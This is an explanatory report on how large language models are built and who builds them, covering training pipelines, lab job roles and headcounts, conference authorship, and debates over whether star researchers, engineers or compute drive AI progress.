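# Who builds AI systems, and whether the skill to improve them is confined to top researchers

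## What building an AI system involves

Chatbots, coding assistants and most other AI systems in everyday use run on large language models. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. During training, a computer processes trillions of words and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the next predictions. People gather the text, design the function, write the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and test how well the trained model works.

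A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains models whose general capability is at or near the best of the time. Three job titles are common at these labs. A research scientist chooses questions, proposes methods and interprets experiments. A research engineer builds and runs the experiments and the training systems, and often contributes ideas too. A machine learning (ML) engineer is a software engineer who builds, trains or deploys models that learn from data. People disagree about how much of the skill this work requires is confined to a few exceptional researchers, and how much any good engineer has. The answer affects who can catch up with the frontier labs, and how good an AI system would have to be to take over the work of improving AI.

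### From raw text to a working model

Frontier labs publish little about how they build their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives a fuller account. The team released six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, along with the training data, code and logs. The models compete with other open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) but not with the very best models. Still, the order in which the team did the work is a fair guide to how others build theirs.

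The work starts with data. Software and ML engineers write programs that collect web pages, computer code, scientific writing and other text, and filter out what is corrupted or repetitive. Increasingly, they also generate text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a process in which developers label source material by subject, pick a balanced sample, generate new examples from it, and run each one through checks that accept it, send it back for repair or drop it. The largest K2 model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the team's pipelines produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the model family. Intuition is a poor guide to which data to include. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account of how the company trained a small open model, warns that adding research papers can make a small model worse because their prose is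 so specialised. It also ranks the choice of data as the second most important influence on the result, after how often a team trains.

The next step is to choose the architecture, the layout of the function itself. Research scientists propose changes and research engineers build and test them, almost always starting from an existing design. The K2 Team kept the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models, and copied the dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. It also made its own change, combining in one model an established way of switching on only part of the network for each token with a new one. That model nearly matches a conventional model while using about a seventh as many parameters at a time.

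Scientists and engineers then run small-scale experiments together, since nobody can afford to try every option at full size. *K2-Horizon* describes one such experiment on batch size, the amount of text the model processes between one adjustment and the next. The team first aimed for 67 million tokens, close to what the Chinese lab DeepSeek had used. It scaled that target down for three small models and compared it with a batch half as large, trying nine learning rates (the size of each adjustment) for every setting. The smaller batch cut the error on the training text by between 2.7% and 5.1%. On text held back from training, the error fell by about 1% for one model and less than half a percent for another, and rose very slightly for the third, but the team still halved the batch size.

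The large training run comes next and uses most of the computing power. Research engineers and infrastructure engineers keep it running. The run for the largest K2 model took 450,000 steps. Hardware fails during training, and the error occasionally jumps. The run usually restarts from the latest saved copy, but the K2 run had to go back further 40 times. Near the end of the first phase, its error jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Roughly a thousand steps later the run got stuck again, and it restarted more than forty times from one saved copy before going back to an earlier one allowed it to continue. The team had deliberately allowed this loop so that repeated failure at one spot would bring in an engineer to decide how far to go back.

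The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet much of an assistant. Research scientists, research engineers and ML engineers all work on the further training that makes it one. The K2 Team first trained its largest model on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material and extended the length of text it could handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, for instance with a search engine or inside a sealed-off computer, a checking program scores the outcome, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Anthropic has advertised a job, *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator*, that involves designing such practice environments for office work. Many companies also pay data workers to write sample answers or rank the model's own, then use those answers and rankings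 to train the model.

Teams evaluate the model throughout this process. Research engineers, like those OpenAI sought in *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments*, build the tests and work out what the model still cannot do. In tests, the largest K2 model struggled with unfamiliar software for AI agents, so the team focused its last round of training on that weakness.

The final step is serving the model to users, a job for software engineers and ML engineers. They have to make it answer requests quickly and cheaply. The K2 Team shrank its largest model from 706 to 214 gibibytes of memory by storing most of the parameters at lower precision, and the model's average score on seven tests fell by 0.6 points.

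### Where labs draw the line between research and engineering

Job titles separate research scientists from research engineers more neatly than the work does. Chip Huyen writes in *Research scientist vs. research engineer* that scientists come up with original ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments that test them. Scientist jobs typically require a doctorate or first-author papers at leading conferences, while engineer jobs typically don't. But Huyen adds that some teams make no distinction between the two roles.

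Google DeepMind separates research engineers from research scientists, at least on paper. Its advertisement *Research Engineer, Education* describes research engineers as working closely with research scientists to turn research ideas into large working systems. OpenAI has advertised a single opening under three titles, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, and uses a joint engineer and scientist title in *Personal AGI (Post Training)*, an advertisement for work on the further training of models. Anthropic has gone furthest in merging the roles. On an earlier careers page, *Join the team*, it gave every research and engineering hire the same title and argued that large models had dissolved the old boundary between the two. It also acknowledged there that candidates still tended to be stronger in either research or engineering, and that it interviewed the two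 groups differently.

The credits on published models fit Anthropic's description better than Google DeepMind's. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists its contributors by task, and the same four people appear under all five training headings, which include validating the architecture, tuning the cluster and emergency debugging. That was a small project, and a company with thousands of staff can hire more specialists. Still, labs give different job titles to much the same work, so a count of "researchers" by title will differ from lab to lab.

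### Compute, recipe and research taste

Arguments about who drives progress lean on three ideas besides the job titles.

Compute is the computing power used to train models and run experiments. Hugging Face gives the example of a group that has 100 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, for three months. That gives the group a little over 200,000 chip-hours to divide between training one sizeable model and running many small tests.

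A recipe is the detailed know-how behind a training run: the data mix, the settings, the order of steps and the failures to avoid. The K2 Team's halved batch size is one part of a recipe. A rival who copied the architecture but did not know about the batch size would have to repeat the experiments that led to it or train without it. Much of this know-how is never published, even in the open part of the field. Hugging Face complains that published reports show only what worked and leave out episodes like its own decision to restart a run after a trillion tokens.

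Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. If a team has fifty ideas for improving a model but only enough chips to test five, a researcher with taste will pick a better five. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure this skill in language models, separates choosing which problem deserves the effort from choosing which experiment would settle it. Taste also includes judging when to believe a result. The K2 batch-size tests gave mostly consistent results, and the team had no formula for deciding what to do about the exceptions.

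Experienced researchers share some taste in research projects. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them which of two AI safety research proposals was better, let them argue over their disagreements, and kept only the judgements they felt strongly about. On the resulting 92 pairs, estimated agreement among the researchers was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic's Fable 5 model matched the human preference 60% of the time. The benchmark measures agreement with other researchers, so it doesn't show whether the preferred projects would have worked.

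### Three questions in one

The claim that a few top researchers drive AI progress can mean several things, and people often present evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

The number of people involved in building an AI system varies widely. *K2-Horizon* lists about 90 contributors. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough compute could probably now carry out the main training of a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, with a few more people for each extra domain. Dozens of contributors spent a year building BLOOM, Hugging Face's own first large model. Much of the difference presumably comes from the software and published know-how that later teams inherited, and repeating a known result is also easier than achieving it first. A small team doesn't prove that the work requires rare talent, just as two people can fly an airliner though pilots are not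 especially scarce.

Skilled people may be rare because few have the ability, or only because few have the experience. Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains once a year. If so, skilled people are scarce partly because there are too few large clusters to practise on. Anthropic's hiring partly supports this explanation. About half of its technical staff had no earlier experience of machine learning, according to its current careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. This shows that able people can learn the field on the job, but not that such people are common, because Anthropic may be selecting for a rare ability.

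In its *AI Talent Report* (2025), the US Council of Economic Advisers counted people with relevant training as part of the supply of AI talent, whatever their present job, reasoning that workers move into a growing field from neighbouring ones. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but they awarded another 1,484 in computer science, and the council thought many of those graduates could do the software side of the work. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's commentary for the Brookings Institution, argues instead that the labs may need doctoral-level people who know the details of hardware and mathematics thoroughly, and that such people take years to train. Both could be right, because the skill needed to contribute to AI work differs from the skill needed to extend the frontier.

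The last question is whether progress would slow if the best people were gone. Counting researchers can't answer this, because it depends on how soon someone else would have had the same ideas. If that would have taken six months, losing the inventor delays progress by six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. Anthropic sells a product that does the rest, so it has some reason to favor this view. More importantly, setting direction can matter more than its share of the work suggests. A team that spends an afternoon choosing the wrong experiment may then waste a month running it, however competently.

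### Who counts as a "top researcher"

"Building an AI system" has a broad meaning and a narrow one, and the broad one covers roughly a hundred times as many people.

In the broad sense, a top researcher is someone with a paper at a leading conference. NeurIPS (2025), one of the largest in machine learning, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. Most papers have several authors, so across the leading conferences this group includes tens of thousands of people. It is also growing quickly. At ICLR, another of the main conferences, papers under review rose from 18,791 for the 2026 meeting to 40,458 for 2027, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in computer science papers to an increase in the number of authors, and very little to each author writing more.

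In the narrow sense, a top researcher is someone who can lead a frontier training run. Nobody has a proper count of these people. The Brookings commentary reports an accomplished technologist's remark that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has since grown. Hundreds is a reasonable guess today, but it is based on little more than that remark.

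"Top researchers" can mean people who publish papers or people who train large AI systems, and the two groups overlap less than the shared label suggests. A conference paper may report experiments that used only a handful of chips, while an engineer who has spent three years fixing large training runs may have published nothing because their employer keeps its methods secret. Such engineers can easily be scarce even if people who can write such papers are not.

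## How many people build AI systems, and who they are

Perhaps a few hundred people could lead a frontier training run. The frontier labs employ several thousand technical staff, tens of thousands of researchers publish at the leading conferences, and far more software engineers could in principle do some part of the work. There are also data workers, who write and grade training material, but their number is unknown. The best figures are for companies' total staff and for conference authors, but neither is quite the group that people have in mind when they argue about whether top researchers drive progress.

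### People who could lead a frontier training run

The figures for this group, such as the 100 people in the Brookings commentary, are insiders' guesses with no stated method. An insider knows the people at one or two labs and has to guess about the rest, especially the Chinese ones. The count also depends on what "lead" means. Someone who has already chosen the data mix and settings for a very large run clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether to count an engineer who has worked on three such runs and could probably take charge of a fourth with a good team.

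A rough calculation gives the order of magnitude. If fifteen companies train models at or near the frontier, and each has ten to thirty people who could replace the leader of a training run, there are 150 to 450 such people. Both inputs are assumptions, but it would be hard to justify values that bring the total to several thousand. The total can't be much lower either, because a company with only one such person would be taking a large risk with an expensive cluster.

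*Who Wants to Be an AI Millionaire?* (Rumage, 2025), an article for the technology jobs site Built In, describes a hiring wish list that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drew up. People in the industry called it "The List", and it included people who had worked on ChatGPT and GPT-4. A list like this is partly based on reputation, because an outside recruiter can read the names on a famous paper but can't easily tell who got a stalled training run going again. It probably misses some people who could lead a training run and includes some who couldn't.

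### Staff at the frontier labs

Anthropic has the most reliable headcount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that the company had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The numbers come from the paperwork for the company's share sale, which includes Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated October 26. American law makes a company liable for false statements in such a filing, so these numbers are more trustworthy than leaked ones.

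Figures for OpenAI's headcount come mostly from leaks. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart that the technology news site The Information keeps up to date, put the company at more than 3,000 employees in late November 2025 (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025). Fortune (2026), relaying a Financial Times report that relied on two unnamed people, wrote that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees by March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The July version of The Information's chart still gave roughly 4,500 (Palazzolo, 2026). The plan required almost 400 extra people a month, so either hiring had stalled or the July figure was out of date. OpenAI could plausibly have between 4,500 and 8,000 employees at the end of 2026.

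Headcounts go out of date quickly at companies growing this fast. At Anthropic's average growth rate since the end of 2024, nearly 9% a month, a six-month-old count is about 40% too low. When Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI companies, calculates revenue per employee, it assumes that staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. That is reasonable over a short gap but unreliable over a long one. For example, OpenAI grew by about half between the November chart and the March report. At that pace, it would have about 12,000 employees by the end of December, 50% more than the company was planning for.

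Estimates from data vendors can be much further off. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026) gives 10,021 employees for June 2026, more than twice the number that journalists reported for OpenAI at about that time. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company, but Revelio Labs classes it as a financial services firm. Data vendors typically work from online profiles, where anyone can name OpenAI as an employer, and this may explain the error.

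Even an exact headcount for Google DeepMind would not be comparable with OpenAI's, because DeepMind is part of a much larger company. Where a company has many other businesses, Epoch AI counts the staff of its main AI division. OpenAI's total includes many people in support jobs whose counterparts at Google work outside DeepMind. Some Google employees who work on AI research or products may also be outside the division. Chinese labs are even harder to count, and Epoch AI has so far left out Alibaba because there is too little data.

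All these totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Job advertisements give some idea of the mix. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts the roles that the leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Some of that growth is in technical jobs, because both companies were hiring engineers to help customers use AI. These engineers know the models well but don't build them.

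If existing staff had the same mix of roles as the openings, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 320. Both figures are probably too low, because openings show where a company is growing. The sales share has risen so quickly that existing staff likely include proportionally more researchers. The categories also overlap, because engineers at Anthropic do a lot of research, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman spends most of his time writing code, according to Palazzolo.

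Excluding only sales staff gives a generous upper estimate of around 3,700 people at Anthropic and 3,200 at OpenAI, including many accountants and office managers. So the two companies together probably have between 1,000 and 7,000 people who build models or the software around them. A number near the middle of that range seems most likely, since engineers must make up a good part of the staff outside research and sales.

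The advertisements also suggest that most of the labs' growth is not in research. Denain and Hutcheson put OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips at 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in total. Roughly 50 of those were for researchers. That month, the company was reportedly planning to add 3,500 people. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or to none, so the 50 can't be turned into a number of new researchers. Still, growth in a lab's total headcount overstates the growth of its research effort.

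### Researchers who publish

Published researchers are much easier to count, because conference papers list their authors. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang started with the 25,677 people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. They used AI tools to find where more than 10,000 of these people had studied and where they now worked. They count 5,823 papers, more than the 5,290 the conference reports, presumably because they include its smaller tracks.

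The study repeats an earlier one by MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, so its results can be compared with those for 2022. In the table, "Chinese-educated" means that a researcher earned an undergraduate degree in China.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Authors who are Chinese-educated | 46% | 57% |
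| Chinese-educated authors who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-educated authors in the US for each US-educated author in China | 46 | 30 |
| Top-ranked institution | Google | Peking University |

If the sample represents all the authors, about 10,500 of them work in China and about 8,700 in the United States. But Carnegie puts the United States' net gain of researchers at 2,145 and China's net loss at 1,729. The United States also keeps 89% of the researchers it educates, compared with 77% for South Korea, 69% for China and 60% for Europe.

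Chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point rise in China's share since 2022. The 2022 sample was much smaller, but even with only 500 authors the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Co-authors often work in the same country, which widens the margin, but only somewhat. A more serious worry is that the software may match authors to the wrong careers. Many Chinese names look the same in the Latin alphabet, so these mistakes are most likely in the group whose numbers rose most.

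A bigger problem is that the study counts only people who publish. Google may have lost first place to Peking University because it has fewer researchers, or because it lets them publish less. The largest closed labs are American, so secrecy probably hides more researchers in the United States than in China. It could also raise the measured share of Chinese-educated researchers who stay in China, because a Peking University graduate who joins OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the sample. The study is good evidence that China now has a very large number of productive AI researchers, but weaker evidence that the United States has fallen behind in the kind of people who build frontier models.

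Papers at one year's NeurIPS meeting had more than 25,000 authors. An author list can include a student who ran one set of experiments as well as the person who had the idea, so the group is broader than Carnegie implies when it calls NeurIPS authors "elite research talent" and compares them to Navy SEALs.

Tax and payroll records make it possible to track researchers who have stopped publishing. Economists linked academic publication records to the US Census Bureau's data on employers and employees to follow 42,000 AI researchers over two decades, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. By 2019, 68% of the researchers worked in industry, up from 48% in 2001. The median age of those in industry fell from 39 to 37 over the period, while in universities it stayed at 42. Women's share of AI researchers rose from 16% to 29% in universities but only from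 19% to 23% in industry.

In the same study, young researchers account for the rise in moves from universities to companies, and many of them joined firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Moves became more frequent after 2017, the year Google researchers published the transformer. The share of industry researchers born in the United States fell by 5.5 percentage points, while the shares from China and India rose by 3.8 and 2.0 points.

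Researchers who left universities for good then wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average, and became 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all. These figures, which predate the labs' current level of secrecy, are the best available measure of how much counting papers understates the industrial workforce. They suggest that for each company researcher who appears at a conference in a given year, there may be one or two others of similar training who don't.

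The employment data end in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the 68% figure is probably out of date. Even in 2019 it was too low for everyone doing AI work, because the sample included only people who had published. An engineer who went straight from a bachelor's degree to Google and never wrote a paper isn't counted.

### The wider pool of engineers

The next group is people who could work on AI systems, whether or not they do now. The United States alone has well over a million software developers, but only some of them could train a model, and opinions differ on how many. The Council of Economic Advisers, which counts people by their training, judged 154 of the 2,320 degree subjects at American institutions to be relevant to AI. These range from artificial intelligence to metallurgical engineering, which matters for making chips. About 55% of the relevant degrees awarded in 2022 were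 on the software side.

This supply has grown steadily. Between 2010 and 2022, the number of relevant bachelor's degrees more than doubled, while master's degrees rose by 71% and doctorates by 48%. Demand seems to have grown faster. Job advertisements for people with AI software skills increased by 31.7% a year between 2015 and 2022, while relevant software degrees grew by 8.2% a year at bachelor's level and 2.9% at doctoral level. The council concluded that supply was probably lagging, though it cautioned that degrees and advertisements are too different to compare in absolute numbers.

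The gap is likely to be smaller than those growth rates suggest. An employer who adds "neural networks" to the description of an existing job increases the count of AI advertisements without needing more people. Annual degree counts also leave out everyone who graduated in earlier years. At the 2022 rate, American universities would award nearly 30,000 computer science doctorates in twenty years. The number of graduates from the past twenty years who are still in the country is lower, because universities used to award fewer doctorates and because more than half of AI-relevant doctorates go to people who aren't US citizens, some of whom leave. But it is still many times the number of researchers at any frontier lab.

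Other countries add to the pool. China awards more AI-relevant bachelor's degrees and doctorates than the United States, and India awards more bachelor's degrees. Some people enter the field without a degree. The council mentions that OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school, though such hires are presumably too rare to change the totals much.

Many software engineers were also looking for work when Meta was bidding for its star recruits. By August 2025, advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed had fallen by more than 70% since March 2022, according to Rumage. Recent graduates made up only 7% of new hires at the fifteen largest technology companies, less than half their share in 2019. A general shortage of programmers therefore can't explain the bidding wars. Either the labs wanted something that most programmers lack, or they were paying for people who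 could start at once and had already seen how a rival does things.

The pool could be widened almost indefinitely. The council includes chip designers and data-centre technicians because AI systems can't run without their work. It leaves out the electricity industry, which had 412,000 American workers in 2024, and the builders of offices, factories and data centres, who numbered 923,000. The AI industry needs these people, but hardly anyone thinks their skill determines how quickly the models improve.

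### Data workers and paid experts

Lab headcounts leave out most of the people who write and grade training material. Epoch AI looks for figures on full-time permanent staff and excludes part-time data contractors. In the March 2026 survey of job advertisements, Elon Musk's xAI had 27 openings for work on human data, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated openings for labellers. Denain and Hutcheson write that other labs also use human labelling on a large scale, but tend to outsource it or hire less visibly.

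xAI's headcount includes employees who grade answers, but OpenAI's excludes people who do the same job for it through a contractor. A lab could use a thousand such contract workers or ten thousand without changing its reported headcount. They may well outnumber the labs' entire permanent workforce, but this is a guess without figures from the contractors.

The work now involves much more than ranking a model's answers. For many professions, only someone who knows the job can supply realistic tasks for reinforcement learning and a way to check the results. For instance, an accountant might set up a company's books with three errors and describe how to correct them. One Anthropic team that builds practice environments also manages relationships with outside vendors. Another Anthropic team was building long, highly realistic tasks for AI agents.

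It is debatable whether these people "build AI" in the sense that matters here. Their knowledge can be rare. There are few paediatric cardiologists, for example, and a model that learns from one may get noticeably better at the field. But that skill is medical, and plenty of people outside the AI industry have it. Labs are also trying to reduce their need for experts. OpenAI was recruiting researchers to develop training methods that use simulators, feedback from models, and self-play, in which a model practises against itself.

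### How star recruits differ from ordinary lab staff

The people companies compete hardest to hire mostly have conventional academic backgrounds. Built In looked at 38 researchers and engineers who had changed jobs in the summer of 2025, mostly to join Meta. More than 60% had a doctorate in computer science, with Stanford the most common university, followed by MIT and Carnegie Mellon. Nearly all had published influential papers, and many had worked on well-known models such as OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini.

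Ordinary technical staff have doctorates at a similar rate. About half of Anthropic's have one, compared with the 60% of the Built In group who have one in computer science. The difference could easily be chance, because the Built In group has only 38 people, which would give a margin of error of about 16 percentage points even if they had been chosen at random. The comparison also isn't exact, since Anthropic's figure covers doctorates in every subject. Some of the other star recruits may have doctorates in physics or mathematics, which would widen the gap a little.

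The clearer difference is that the recruits in the Built In group had made their reputations in machine learning, while about half of Anthropic's technical staff came from outside the field. OpenAI seems to rely more on experienced people than Anthropic does. Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from companies with large machine learning groups, such as Google, Nvidia and Meta. But "many" could mean well under half, so the two labs may be more alike than this suggests.

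The Built In sample can't show that writing papers or working on famous models makes someone good at the work. Recruiters from other companies use papers and famous models to find candidates, so Meta's hires would tend to have this experience even if it had little to do with their ability to run a large project. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, doesn't fit the pattern. He left MIT without a bachelor's degree and founded Scale AI, a company that organises data labelling.

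Rumage adds that many of the recruits began their doctorates more than a decade before they were recruited, when neural networks were still an academic curiosity. They are few partly because the field was small when they entered it, and no amount of money can increase the number of people who started then. At Anthropic, at least four in five employees joined after the end of 2024. If the star recruits are valuable because of their long experience, there will be many more people like them in ten years, provided the newer staff stay in the field.

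## Three views of whose skill makes AI better

People in the industry disagree about whose skill makes AI systems better, and counting the people who build them doesn't settle it. The star-researcher view is that a few top researchers set the pace. The engineering view is that strong engineers matter just as much. The compute view is that compute and accumulated know-how deserve most of the credit, and that a lab could swap most of its capable staff for other capable staff and lose little. Several of the people who argued for these views were hiring at the time, and hardly anyone holds just one of them.

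### A few top researchers set the pace

The case for the star-researcher view starts with the cost of experiments. The computing power for one complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, or even more than 100 million (roughly $14 million), according to Wallstreetcn's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr about the bidding for AI staff. At that price, choosing the wrong direction costs far more than several researchers' salaries.

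The argument rests on two more premises: most ideas for improving a model fail, and few people can tell beforehand which ones are worth the computing power, or can keep a huge training run on course. If both are true, a lab's progress depends heavily on who chooses the ideas.

To use made-up numbers, suppose one idea in twenty works and a lab has enough chips to test ten a quarter. If it picks at random, it finds one improvement every two quarters on average. A researcher whose picks work one time in five finds two a quarter with the same chips, four times as many. This advantage shrinks as testing takes less compute, because a lab that could test all its ideas wouldn't need anyone to pick. So the argument is weaker where small experiments reliably predict results at full size.

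OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a more ambitious version on television in August 2025. He said companies were betting that only a few algorithmic ideas were still missing on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find them (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*). This adds the premise that the missing ideas are few and large, because a handful of people could not matter so much if progress came from many small fixes.

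Altman doubted part of the bet he was explaining. He guessed that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people in the world could do this kind of work, and said that some companies had just gone after "a few shiny names". Meta was trying to hire his staff at the time, so he had a reason to play down how special they were. He also said that OpenAI could probably find many thousands of such people, fewer than he thought existed. If able people are hard to identify, a company may do well to bid for the ones it has already heard of, even if they are no better than the rest.

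People who think the talent is much scarcer than that usually cite an insider's estimate. The lowest, 100 people, appears in the Brookings commentary from early 2025. The venture capitalist who wrote it recalls hearing the figure "once" from a technologist he doesn't name. He thinks very few people can extend what models are able to do, whereas thousands of outsiders could do most of the jobs at a company like Airbnb.

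Other insiders give higher numbers. Several estimated that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide were qualified to build the most advanced language models, according to *AI人才争夺战内幕* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune's Chinese edition. In 36Kr's 2026 article, a recruiter who goes by York said that only 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training, the main training run on general text. A human resources employee at ByteDance, the maker of TikTok, told 36Kr that the company's 2024 list of core researchers to pursue had a few hundred names.

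All these figures are anecdotal, and York makes a living finding people who are hard to find. The estimates also describe different jobs at different times, so York's estimate of 200 people in China doesn't contradict the technologist's estimate of 100 worldwide.

A more serious problem is that the figures probably count people who have already done the job. 36Kr explains that only a few companies have enough chips and data for a very large run, and very few people there get to lead one. York's number could be about 200 even if another 20,000 people in China were able to learn the job but had no cluster to learn on.

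ByteDance's choice of leader gives some support to the idea that experience, at least, is essential. The former head of Seed, its AI research group, was a senior specialist in algorithms and system design whose experience came mostly from search, recommendation and advertising. In 2025 ByteDance gave the job to Wu Yonghui, a former Google DeepMind vice president who had worked closely on the Gemini models. 36Kr concludes that large-model training needs leaders who have done it themselves. That may be right, but a single change of leader isn't enough to separate the effect of Wu's experience from the effects of everything else that changed at ByteDance that year.

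### Strong engineers matter as much as researchers

In 2021 Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety research more than a shortage of researchers was. Before OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, people could mostly only predict what might go wrong with AI systems, but afterward they could run experiments on a real one. These experiments needed custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Jones argued that researchers could no longer write a quick prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up, because even the prototype now took serious engineering.

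Jones was writing about safety research, though he said people at several other organisations felt the same. A year later, in *It’s time to become an ML engineer*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman made a similar claim about AI progress in general. He argued that labs make progress by building models with more computing power than anyone has used before, studying what those models can do, and using what they learn to build the next ones. The computing power is useless without software that coordinates many machines, serves models to customers quickly and lets a small team manage an enormous system. Good execution therefore multiplies the value of everything else, and he concluded that great engineers could contribute "at the same level as great researchers". He added that engineers with no background in machine learning could be useful from their first day.

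Neither Jones nor Brockman said that anyone could do the work. Jones considered great software engineering skill a strict requirement. His test for applicants was whether they could write a substantial addition to a major machine learning library, such as PyTorch, either now or after a month or two of preparation. Brockman asked applicants for evidence of "exceptional accomplishment" and said that only about half of the engineers he had seen enter the field succeeded. On the engineering view, more kinds of talent matter, but they could still be rare. Both men were also writing to attract applicants, which gave them a reason to stress how much engineers matter.

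At a conference in 2025, when star researchers were earning millions, Brockman was asked whether the claim still held. He said it was if anything "even more true", according to the transcript published by AI Engineer (2025), because the engineering had become much harder. In 2012 engineers had to write fast code for a graphics processor, whereas labs now had to make 100,000 processors work together and run complicated reinforcement learning systems. But he also said that a team without an idea has nothing to build. On his account, engineers and researchers are equally necessary, but they may not be equally scarce or equally hard to replace.

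Elon Musk went further and abolished the title of researcher at his company xAI in July 2025, calling the distinction between researchers and engineers a disguised two-tier system. "There are only engineers," he wrote, as NDTV reports. He also claimed that his rocket company, SpaceX, did more meaningful research on rockets and satellites than all the world's university laboratories combined. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that merging research with engineering could stifle innovation, according to The Hans India's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun Warns Musk’s Plan to Merge Research*.

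Musk's comparison holds only if AI is like rocketry, where the physics is well understood and most of the difficulty lies in building something that works. If AI still lacks some basic ideas, LeCun has the better case. Either way, abolishing a title doesn't show that everyone at xAI can do the same work.

The labs do trust engineers with their most expensive projects. In *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, Anthropic advertises for a research engineer to join the team that trains its production models. The job is to make sure frontier models train reliably and efficiently.

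AI now does much of the engineering, which is a difficulty for the engineering view. At the 2025 conference, Brockman said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a low double-digit percentage of the company's code changes entirely by itself. By February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Anthropic's chief executive in *Dario Amodei*, models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. Amodei called this a weak measure, because engineers also set up clusters, test features and write memos. But he expected models to handle all of coding within one or two years. If he is right, strong engineers may have been a bottleneck only during the period Jones and Brockman were describing.

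### Compute and know-how do most of the work

The best-known argument for the compute view is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton starts from the falling price of computation. Available computing power looks fixed over the few years of a research project, so researchers try to improve a system by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, partly because the added knowledge complicates the system and makes it worse at using more computation. Eventually a general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it. Sutton thinks two kinds of method can keep improving as computing power grows: search, which examines huge numbers of possibilities, and learning.

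He gives four examples. In 1997 a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had been working on methods based on human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, helped by programs that learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that searched for edges and other features researchers had chosen.

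The examples are good evidence that computation tends to beat expert knowledge of a subject in the long run. They are much weaker evidence that researchers are replaceable, because people had to invent the search and learning methods that won. The chess example can even support the star-researcher view, because if most specialists backed the wrong approach, good judgement about direction was rare. Sutton's argument is also about falling computing prices, which benefit every lab, so it doesn't show that the lab with the most chips this year will build the best model.

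Amodei holds a version of the compute view that is closer to how labs work today. He told Patel that he still believed what he had called the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, which is that seven factors matter more than clever new techniques. The first five are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working as the model grows. The last two concern numerical stability, which keeps the calculations from going wrong during training.

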